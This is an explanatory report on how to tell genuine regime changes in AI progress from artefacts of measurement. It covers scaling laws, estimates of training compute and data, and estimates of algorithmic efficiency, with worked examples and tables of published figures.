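# Identifying regime changes in AI progress from joint shifts in compute, data and algorithmic efficiency

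## What counts as a regime change in AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress usually plot some quantity over time, such as the computing power used for the largest models or the best score on a test, then fit a line and extend it. This works as long as the conditions that produced the trend continue. A regime change is a point at which those conditions end, and capability starts to grow at a different rate or respond differently to the resources developers put in.

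Researchers have proposed several such points. *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), from the research institute Epoch AI, dated one to between 2010 and 2012, when deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) took off. The computing power used to train notable models went from doubling about every twenty months to doubling about every six. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated another to April 2024, when the best score on a broad index of test results began to climb almost twice as fast. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer, appeared at roughly the same time. Because the first finding concerns an input to AI systems and the second concerns their output, linking the two kinds of change takes further evidence.

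### Inputs, trends and effective compute

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the field, names compute, data and algorithmic advances as three inputs that drive progress at the frontier. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Data is what the model learns from: text, including synthetic text written by other models, and the tasks developers set during reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward. The usual unit for text is the token, a word or a piece of one. Algorithmic efficiency measures how much less compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance than at an earlier date. If this year's methods match a two-year-old model's performance with a quarter of its training compute, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold.

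Compute, data and algorithmic efficiency have all grown exponentially, so analysts plot them on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples. A quantity that grows by the same factor every year appears as a straight line, and the slope is its growth rate. The rate can also be expressed as a doubling time. Fivefold growth per year, the *International AI Safety Report*'s figure for the most compute-intensive models, means doubling about every five months.

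Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) explains that if new methods halve the compute needed to reach a given performance each year, effective compute doubles every twelve months even if training compute stays constant. On a logarithmic scale, the two growth rates add. If training compute doubles every six months and efficiency every twelve, effective compute doubles three times a year, or once every four months.

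*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute but warns that one innovation might reduce the compute needed by a factor of two for a tiny model and a factor of ten for a huge one, which no single multiplier can express. Algorithmic efficiency is also hard to observe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that analysts usually infer it as the growth in capability that training compute doesn't explain, much as economists infer productivity from the growth that capital and labor don't explain. Any error in the compute figures therefore produces an opposite error in the efficiency figures.

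### The Chinchilla scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that relates the inputs of training to its result, here the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute. The results favored using most new compute for bigger models, so that ten times the compute would go to a model with 5.5 times the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) trained on only 1.8 times the tokens.

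Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and came to a different answer, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested it with a model named Chinchilla. It had 70 billion parameters against the 280 billion of an earlier model, Gopher, and it learned from more than four times as many tokens on the same compute budget. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. The formula they fitted is

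L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model and B/D^β the penalty for finite data. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

A second rule, which Hoffmann and colleagues took from Kaplan and colleagues, gives training compute as C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, for a total of about six.

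Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. The finite-model penalty is 0.074 and the finite-data penalty is 0.148, so the reducible loss, the part above E, is 0.222. If the developer quadruples compute by training a larger model on the same amount of data, the finite-model penalty falls to 0.046, the finite-data penalty stays at 0.148, and reducible loss falls by about 12.5%. If the developer instead doubles both parameters and tokens, which also quadruples compute, both penalties shrink and reducible loss falls by about 19%.

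This is because each penalty depends on only one of the two quantities, so the one the developer holds fixed sets a floor on the loss. In this example, even an infinitely large model trained on the same 2 trillion tokens would remove only a third of the reducible loss. If a field puts all its compute growth into model size, returns will shrink, then recover once data also start to grow, even if compute keeps growing at the same rate.

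An even split is not always best. With the original constants, spending the whole increase on data cuts reducible loss by about 21%, slightly more than the even split. That result depends heavily on the constants, which later work revised. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. They traced the poor fit of the original constants to an optimizer that had stopped too early and to rounding in the data exponent. The original constants imply an ideal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had 20. The refitted constants (E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348, β = 0.366) imply about 20, the ratio in the example.

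| Use of the extra compute | Cut in reducible loss, constants of Hoffmann and colleagues | Cut in reducible loss, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model only | 12.5% | 20% |
| More data only | 21% | 19% |
| Split evenly | 19% | 22% |

With the refitted constants, the even split beats both alternatives by only two or three percentage points. How much joint growth matters depends on how unbalanced the inputs were initially.

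The ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original paper's parameter counts could be read in three ways, up to 15% apart, and that all three gave about the same ratio. The formula itself has held up less well. Because it adds the two penalties, it implies that an extra billion parameters cuts the loss by the same amount however much data there is. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on hundreds of training runs and found that scaling model and data together lowered the loss by more than an additive formula can represent. Raising the sum of the two penalties to an extra exponent cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Scaling both inputs together therefore helps because neither is left limiting the loss and because each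 makes the other somewhat more useful.

Extrapolation requires even more caution. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) found alternative constants that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit did. Far beyond the measured range, the resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. A new model that misses a scaling law's prediction may therefore reflect only the choice of one fit among many. It becomes evidence of a new regime when it falls outside the range of predictions from all the good fits.

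### Kinks, jumps and joint shifts

A break is a date at which the parameters of a trend change. For a quantity y on a logarithmic scale, with a possible break at date τ, the trend is

log y = a + g·t + J·[t ≥ τ] + d·max(0, t − τ)

The bracket equals one from the break onward and zero before it. J is a sudden shift in level and d a change in slope. If J is zero and d is not, the break is a kink: the line bends but does not come apart. If J is not zero, the break is a jump, whether or not the slope changes too. (Usage varies. The econometrics software firm Estima has "join" for a kink, "crash" for a change of level alone and "full break" for both at once.)

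*Further evidence on breaking trend functions in macroeconomic variables* (Perron, 1997) re-examined two standard cases in economists' decades-long debate over such breaks. It treated the crash of 1929 as a drop in the level of economic series and the slowdown of 1973 as a change in their slope. Training compute may show both kinds of break. The move from a twenty-month to a six-month doubling time around 2010 to 2012 would be a change in slope. Epoch AI also saw, more tentatively, a separate group of very large models from 2015 and 2016 that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as others of the same year and then grew more slowly. That would be a change in both level and slope.

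A jump and a kink affect forecasts very differently. If a quantity has doubled every year, a fourfold jump leaves the old forecast too low by a factor of four from then on. A kink to a six-month doubling time leaves it too low by a factor of two after one year and sixteen after four. The jump therefore looks like the bigger event at first, but it may not be possible to tell from the data which of the two has happened. Hansen (2015), in *Regression Kink With an Unknown Threshold*, knew of no test for whether a series with a break at an unknown date is continuous at the break, and assumed that it was.

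A single-factor break is a break in only one of compute, data and algorithmic efficiency. A joint shift is a set of breaks in two or more of them at dates the evidence cannot distinguish. Whether breaks count as joint therefore depends partly on how precisely they can be dated. If one break falls somewhere in a two-year window and another somewhere in an overlapping window, they count as joint until better data show that they happened at different times. The definition assumes nothing about what caused the breaks.

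A capability regime is a period in which capability grows at a stable rate and depends on its inputs in a stable way. It ends when either condition fails. A break in one input's growth trend does not necessarily end the regime, because faster algorithmic progress can offset slower growth in compute and keep capability on the same trend.

### Three claims that often run together

An acceleration in AI can mean that one input changed pace, that several inputs changed pace together, or that the relationship between inputs and capability changed. Each claim requires different observations to test.

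A researcher can show that an input changed pace using only that input's history, without capability scores. The series needs to be long enough on each side of the proposed date, with the same rule throughout for which models to include, and the difference in slope needs to be too large to be noise. Epoch AI's case for a change between 2010 and 2012 is of this type.

To show that several inputs changed pace together, a researcher needs a separate series for each input, breaks in at least two of them, and overlapping date ranges for those breaks. The series also have to be independent, which is difficult because the rule C = 6ND ties training compute (C) to model size (N) and training tokens (D). If developers start adding tokens faster while model size stays on trend, compute growth must speed up at the same time, so one decision produces a break in both series. An efficiency series derived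 from a compute series is not independent of it either.

Showing that capability depends differently on its inputs requires plotting it against effective compute rather than time. Suppose a capability index rises 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, so the index gains 10 points a year. If the index then starts to gain 20 points a year, effective compute may now be growing a hundredfold a year, with each tenfold increase still adding 10 points, or it may still be growing tenfold a year, with each tenfold increase now adding 20. These cases look identical plotted against time, but plotted against effective compute, new models stay on the old line in the first case and the line becomes steeper in the second. If growth in effective compute later falls back to tenfold a year in the first case, the index returns to gaining 10 points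 a year, whereas in the second case it keeps gaining 20 for as long as effective compute grows tenfold a year.

Algorithmic efficiency is a residual, so when capability grows faster than training compute explains, an analyst can always attribute the difference to higher efficiency, and the trend line will never appear to bend. Comparing old and new methods at several scales avoids this problem. If a new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor for small and large models, it is an ordinary efficiency gain. If that factor grows with scale, each further unit of training compute adds more capability than it used to, and the relation between compute and capability has changed.

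Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used historical data on about 230 models to try to distinguish better use of the same scaling law from a new law. In their main version, better algorithms acted like extra parameters and extra data. In rival versions, the exponents of the scaling law could differ or change over time. The main version predicted held-out results best, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.91, but the rivals reached 0.88 to 0.91. The two explanations could barely be distinguished from these data, even though they spanned a decade that included the arrival of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The data also covered only the initial training on text, not fine-tuning and step-by-step reasoning, where the changes of 2024 were concentrated.

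## Measuring training compute and data over time

Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and many no longer publish how much data. Outsiders therefore estimate most points in the historical series, and a change in their methods can look like a change in AI progress.

### Estimating the compute of one model

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its public database of models, describes two main methods of estimating training compute. One counts operations. For a language model, this gives C = 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the dataset, multiplied by the number of passes if the model sees its data more than once. The other method multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed and the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves. Utilisation in large runs is typically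 30% to 50%, because chips lose time to memory and network delays.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, allows a comparison, because the lab published the figures for both. The model has 671 billion parameters but sends each token through only some of them, about 37 billion. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

C = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

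Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate 18 times too high. The hardware method starts from the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for initial training on Nvidia's H800, which peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24 operations, a range that includes the estimate from counting operations. But DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, where the peak is twice as high, and the same utilisation would then give 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, since the hardware method usually requires a guess about utilisation.

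Compute estimates become much less certain as developers disclose less. Epoch AI grades its estimates by their 90% intervals. These extend a factor of 3 in either direction when the developer reports the details or leaves only a small assumption to make, a factor of 10 when more is ambiguous, and a factor of 31 when the estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges. GPT-4 is in the last group, with a central estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and an interval from about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. With compute growing fivefold a year, a factor of 31 is about two years of growth in either direction.

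Independent errors in compute estimates largely average out over a long series with many models, but shared errors do not. In its 2022 work, Epoch AI often assumed a utilisation of 10% where papers gave none. An analyst who used 10% for old models and 40% for new ones would produce a fourfold jump in estimated compute at the changeover, even if the training runs had not changed.

A worse problem arises when analysts infer a model's compute from its benchmark scores. They fit scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then use the fit to estimate compute for the rest. A sudden gain in capability would then appear in the compute series as a sudden gain in compute, and both series would seem to shift at the same time. Epoch AI labels these estimates and advises leaving them out of any analysis that relates compute to benchmarks. It also records fine-tuning compute in a separate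 column, so the main series can miss growth in later stages of training such as reinforcement learning.

### From a 3.4-month doubling to a six-month one

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold a year. The analysis used about 15 systems, from the image classifier AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing itself. A 2019 addendum put the doubling time before 2012 at about two years, which implied a sharp break around that year.

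Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, soon objected that experiments growing this fast would become unaffordable. The trend did not continue. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had 31 months earlier, whereas a 3.4-month doubling time would have meant a factor of about 550.

Epoch AI's 2022 study of 123 milestone models had far more data and found a slower trend. When the data is split at 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months before that year (95% interval 16 to 31) and every 5.6 months after it (5.0 to 6.2). These intervals are far apart, so the change of pace is hard to dismiss. Splitting at 2012 instead gives doubling times of 19.6 and 5.7 months.

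The date of the break is much less certain. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" chose 2010 from the history of the field rather than by searching the series for the best-fitting break. Several developments came before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in September 2012: researchers were already training large models on graphics chips, several deep networks had posted competitive results, and speech-recognition labs were converting to deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. The paper found a change in slope at the transition but no jump in level. Moving the break by two years barely altered the slopes, which makes them more trustworthy but also means they cannot settle the date. The earlier trend rests on 19 models spread over nearly six decades.

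### Was there a large-scale era?

The same study treated its separate group of very large models as a further era, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015. Compute in this group doubled about every ten months. The authors called this era one of their more speculative contributions, and the finding depends on how they chose the group.

Epoch AI first picked the large models by eye. It then looked for a rule that would reproduce the choice, and settled on models at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of their contemporaries. Any such rule guarantees a gap in compute between the groups, because it sorts models by compute, and it would pick out a group of large models even if no separate group existed. If contemporary models followed a single bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about 22% of them would exceed 0.76 standard deviations. In the study, 20 of 83 did, or 24%. Other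 thresholds gave similar doubling times for the group, but that doesn't show whether the large models are a separate group. Epoch AI also listed 13 models that could reasonably go in either group.

Spending provides better evidence. The study cites rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $12 million for AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, and describes a drastic departure in funding. Its two-trend account also fits developments after 2017, which OpenAI's single trend does not.

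Whether late 2015 was a break depends on the series. Regular models show no break, since their compute doubled every 5.3 months before 2016 and every 5.9 months after, a difference well within the error. The record-holders' compute did jump to a much higher level. It doubled about every seven months before the jump and, leaving out two versions of AlphaGo, every seven and a half months after it. This looks more like a second population of models than a change in the first. A few companies began to pay for much larger runs while everyone else carried on as before. Forecasters of the frontier needed to know about the jump, but it is weak evidence that the whole field had entered a new regime.

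### Compute growth since 2018

In May 2024 Epoch AI repeated the exercise with more than three times as many estimates and dropped the old threshold. It now defined a frontier model as one among the ten largest at its release. The growth rate still depended heavily on which models it counted:

| Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7× to 4.6× |
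| Ten largest at release | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9× to 5.7× |
| Ten largest at release, two AlphaGo versions excluded | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2× | 3.6× to 4.9× |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4× to 12.2× |
| Ten largest language models | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1× to 7.3× |

For notable models as a whole, neither a kink nor a jump reliably fitted the data better than a single exponential. For frontier models, a trend with a break around 2018 fitted better in all 1,000 resamplings of the data, and growth was slower after the break. The break could have come at any time from October 2016 to August 2019. A jump fitted best when the data included AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games, but a kink fitted best when they were excluded. Epoch AI suggested, though not confidently, that researchers before 2018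 had been using little of the hardware available to them and could scale up easily until runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

Language models show how a change in composition can produce a break in a trend. Training compute for the largest language models grew very fast until about mid-2020, then slowed to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's interpretation is that language models started well below the largest systems in other fields, caught up with them, and then grew at the frontier's pace. A forecaster who tracked only language models would have seen a slowdown in 2020 that did not occur across the wider frontier.

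*Trends in AI*, an Epoch AI dashboard updated in November 2026, still gives fivefold a year as the average growth in training compute for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The largest training run Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth from GPT-3 (3 × 10^23 FLOP, May 2020) to Grok 4 (July 2025) works out at about 4.3-fold a year. A single exponential therefore describes the frontier reasonably well through the arrival of reasoning models, although the data are noisy and could hide a modest change.

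### The slowdown in chip supply

Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors: the number of chips in a run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Run length cannot keep growing at this rate, because a three-month run would last a year after little more than three years, and few developers would wait that long while chips and methods improve. If run length stopped growing and nothing replaced it, the growth in training compute measured for these models would drop from 4.2-fold to about 2.7-fold a year.

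Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT had set off a surge of demand and Nvidia was selling its new H100 chip. Epoch AI also saw signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

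These figures are also estimates, with Nvidia's inferred from its revenue and chip prices, and their coverage has changed. In the quarterly table that Epoch AI published in January 2026, the entries for 2022 and 2023 cover only Nvidia and Google chips. AMD, Huawei and Amazon enter in the first quarter of 2024, just when the pace changes. The slowdown is not an artefact of this wider coverage, because it also appears for Nvidia alone. Nvidia's sales of computing power rose 5.8-fold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, but only 2.4-fold from the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2024. Because the table starts in 2022, it is harder to tell whether the slowdown ended a long trend or only a one-year surge.

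In January 2026 Epoch AI had described total computing capacity as growing along one trend, 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two findings are compatible because capacity accumulates over many quarters of sales. Suppose that sales and capacity both grow sixfold a year, and growth in sales then suddenly drops to 2.5-fold. If no chips are retired, capacity still grows 3.9-fold in the next year, 2.9-fold in the year after and 2.6-fold in the third. Growth in capacity therefore slows gradually even when growth in sales drops abruptly, and a single exponential trend can fit the capacity data quite well.

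Training compute can grow faster than chip supply for a while, because developers can run chips for longer and the leading labs can take a larger share of them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total, and that its growth will depend more directly on chip production as their share rises. The slowdown in chip supply may therefore affect training compute gradually, and only after some years.

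### Training sets and the stock of text

There are fewer estimates of growth in training data than in compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the training sets of language models were growing about 3.7-fold a year, while *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) used a rate of about 2.4-fold for its projections. If compute grows fivefold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla rule of scaling parameters and tokens equally, tokens should grow about 2.2-fold a year, the square root of five.

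Across individual models, training data seems to have grown unevenly. GPT-3 in 2020 and Gopher in 2021 both trained on 300 billion tokens, although Gopher was a much larger model. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion in 2022, Meta's Llama 3 on about 15 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 36 trillion in 2025. The publication of the Chinchilla result in 2022 is a plausible date for a break in the growth of training data. But these models are hand-picked, and leading closed developers rarely disclose their token counts, so outsiders can't test the date on the models that matter most.

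How long this growth can last depends on how much text people have written. The first version of the paper by Villalobos and colleagues, in 2022, projected that developers would probably exhaust high-quality text before 2026. The 2024 revision estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that models would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Much of the increase came from evidence that carefully filtered web pages work as well as curated sources such as books, and that models benefit from training on the same text several times. The limit therefore depends on data filtering and training methods as well as on the amount of text.

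A tenfold uncertainty about the stock shifts the date when training sets would reach it by less than three years. If they grow 2.4-fold a year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they would reach 100 trillion tokens in mid-2026, 300 trillion in autumn 2027 and 1,000 trillion in early 2029.

### Why a data limit may leave no date

Running out of new text doesn't stop training. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained some 400 models with varying amounts of repetition and found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text. Beyond that the benefit faded. They modelled the effective amount of data as

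D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repeats after the first pass and R* a constant that they estimated at about 15.4. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the unique text, 16 passes 10.6 times, and no number of passes more than 16.4 times.

Suppose a developer has trained on all the usable text once and keeps increasing the tokens processed 2.4-fold a year only by repeating that text. Effective data then grow 2.3-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second, 1.9-fold in the third, 1.5-fold in the fourth and 1.1-fold in the fifth, while the raw token count stays on its old trend. The constraint is severe by the fifth year but tightens gradually, so an analyst who fits a kink to the effective series will get a date that depends on where the series stops. The formula behind these figures comes from models of up to about 9 billion parameters, so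 the exact numbers may not apply to frontier models.

Synthetic text further extends the supply of training data. In its 2025 technical report on Kimi K2, the Chinese lab Moonshot AI compared ten passes over a set of texts with one pass over ten machine-written rephrasings of each. Accuracy on a test of factual questions was about 24% with the repeated originals and 29% with the rephrasings. But Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed in *Nature* that models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the last. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the original human text in the training data avoids this.

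Synthetic text also makes token counts less reliable for detecting breaks. Ten rephrasings of a page contain about ten times as many tokens as the original but little more information. Reinforcement learning tasks have no natural token count. Developers also reach the limit of available text at different times, depending on which archives they can license and which languages and subjects they need. A shortage of text on one subject can slow a model's progress in that subject even while the total token count keeps rising.

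## Measuring algorithmic efficiency, and why it moves with the other two

A developer can read training compute and token counts from its own records, but not algorithmic efficiency. Researchers estimate it either by fitting a scaling law with a time term to many existing models, or by training models with old and new methods and comparing them. The estimates differ widely, and they depend on compute and data in ways that can make all three series appear to change pace together when only one did.

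### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

In their 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues started from the Chinchilla formula and replaced parameters N and tokens D with effective amounts that grow with the publication date Y:

N_eff = N·e^(g_N·(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(g_D·(Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods make parameters and data go further. Because compute is proportional to N times D, algorithmic efficiency grows at the sum of the two rates. Fitting the formula to models from 2012 to 2023 implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold).

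A fit that assumes one steady rate can't locate a break, so they also let the rate differ before and after a cutoff, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020 as the cutoff. Progress looked faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer appeared. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speedup and warned that the test had too little statistical power to exclude a smaller one.

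Compute also rose over these years, so the fit has to separate the effect of the date from the effect of scale. It can do this only by comparing models of similar age and different size, which works if size is unrelated to the quality of a lab's methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, doubts that the two are unrelated, since labs decide how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work. The fit understates progress if labs with better methods also use more data, because it attributes some of the methods' benefit to data, and it overstates progress if better methods let labs use less data. In simulations with moderate correlations, a true rate of 45% a year was estimated as 16.5% in the first case and 93% in the second.

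Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of algorithmic progress. Their fitted data exponent was about 0.04, compared with 0.37 in controlled experiments, and Whitfill calculates that this difference could exaggerate the rate about ninefold. Compute requirements would then halve every six years instead of every eight months. Whitfill's calculation is a first pass, and Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

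Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid the problem by estimating the effect of compute only within families of models that share a training recipe. They placed models on one capability scale, built from scores on many benchmarks, and assumed

capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

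The estimate of efficiency growth depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a k of 0.20 and fourfold growth a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 0.12 and twentyfold. A lower k raises the estimate in two ways, because it attributes more of the capability gain to better methods and makes each point of capability equivalent to more compute. Including statistical error, estimates across model families range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year.

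Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, related scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to compute, release period and developer for 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Methods shared across the field became 7.5 times as efficient between the first period and the last, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Even after they accounted for date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. That gap equals about three years of shared progress, so an efficiency series built from a handful of record-setting models can shift just because a different kind of model sets the record.

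Higher estimates come from tracking the least compute any model has used to reach a fixed capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) did this at many capability levels. The median rate at which the required compute fell was 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average was about 60-fold.

### Retraining old and new methods

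Experiments avoid the selection problem because the researcher decides how much compute each method gets. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an early example in image recognition, found a 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did the same for language models. They trained small transformers with individual components swapped for older versions, and compared them with an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced. Most components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, improved it 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains.

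This is far below the 22,000-fold gain over about a decade that Ho and colleagues had inferred. Training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes explained much of the gap, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute. At about 10^22 FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated gain from switching to transformers was 352-fold. Rebalancing parameters and data in line with the Chinchilla result contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Together, these multiply to a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year.

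The estimate's weak point is its extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) notes that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate extends five orders of magnitude beyond them. Gundlach and colleagues also accept that better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than theirs did.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025 and trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer recipes and data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, measured on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They say this figure is low because the runs were too small for some methods to help, and because the experiment left out better tokenizers and synthetic data.

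| Source | Method | Efficiency growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Scaling law with a time term | 2.7× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Compute slope from model families, then remainder | 6× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Regression on compute, period and developer | About 3.5× |
| MIRI | Least compute to reach a fixed capability | 16× (median) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Retraining, extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1× |
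| Patel and Han | Retraining at small scale, including data | 1.57× |

Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's survey of estimates of algorithmic progress, put the rate at around tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates and got about 2.5-fold, with a range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold, but that pool mainly measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train one. Because published figures can measure different things, agreement between them can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One of them measures training compute, and another comes from the prices of running open models.

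### The residual problem

Most of the fitted estimates are residuals, so they depend on the compute figures being right. Suppose capability results imply that effective compute grows 12-fold a year. Analysts who think training compute grows 4-fold will conclude that efficiency grows 3-fold, but if compute actually grows 6-fold, efficiency grows only 2-fold.

An error that starts at a particular date produces two false breaks. Suppose compute grows 4-fold a year throughout, but analysts adopt a new estimation method in 2024 and estimate 6-fold growth from then on. In 2024 their compute series speeds up and their efficiency series slows from 3-fold to 2-fold a year, although neither true growth rate has changed. A one-time error, such as one caused by a change in assumed chip utilisation, also shifts both series. If it raises estimated compute fourfold, it cuts estimated efficiency to a quarter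 of its previous level.

When analysts miss some of the compute developers use, a break in compute can look like a break in efficiency. For example, developers might increase compute growth from 4-fold to 6-fold a year, but put the extra compute into reinforcement learning that the compute series leaves out. If that compute is as useful as the rest, effective compute now grows 18-fold a year. Recorded compute still grows 4-fold, so efficiency growth appears to rise from 3-fold to 4.5-fold.

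Published figures vary widely enough to allow such errors. Multiplying the fivefold compute growth in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by the sixfold efficiency growth from Ho, Denain and colleagues gives 30-fold growth in effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a deliberately conservative tenfold, which would imply only twofold efficiency growth if compute grew fivefold.

These errors either shift the estimates of compute and efficiency in opposite directions or shift only one of them, so a mistaken compute estimate can't by itself make both seem to accelerate.

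### Gains that depend on scale

Methods that work better in larger models can do exactly that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with a deliberately extreme case. Let T be training compute, A the quality of the available algorithms and C an index of capability that would track compute if algorithms stood still. Analysts usually assume C = A·T and calculate A as C/T. Suppose instead that

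C = min(A, T)·T

so that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. As long as T is below A, the analyst's measure C/T simply equals T. If compute grows 4-fold a year, measured efficiency also grows 4-fold, even if nobody has a new idea. If compute growth rises to 6-fold, so does measured efficiency growth. Once T overtakes A, measured efficiency stops growing altogether, although compute is still on trend.

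Real methods fall between this case and a constant multiplier. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern transformers that share one design and differ only in compute. Against an LSTM baseline, their measured efficiency grows about 63% a year if compute grows at its historical rate of about 4.1-fold a year. If the advantage follows a power law, 6-fold compute growth would raise that to about 86%, again without any new method. Against a standard transformer that lacks one of their features, the same models are always twice as efficient, so measured progress is zero however fast compute grows.

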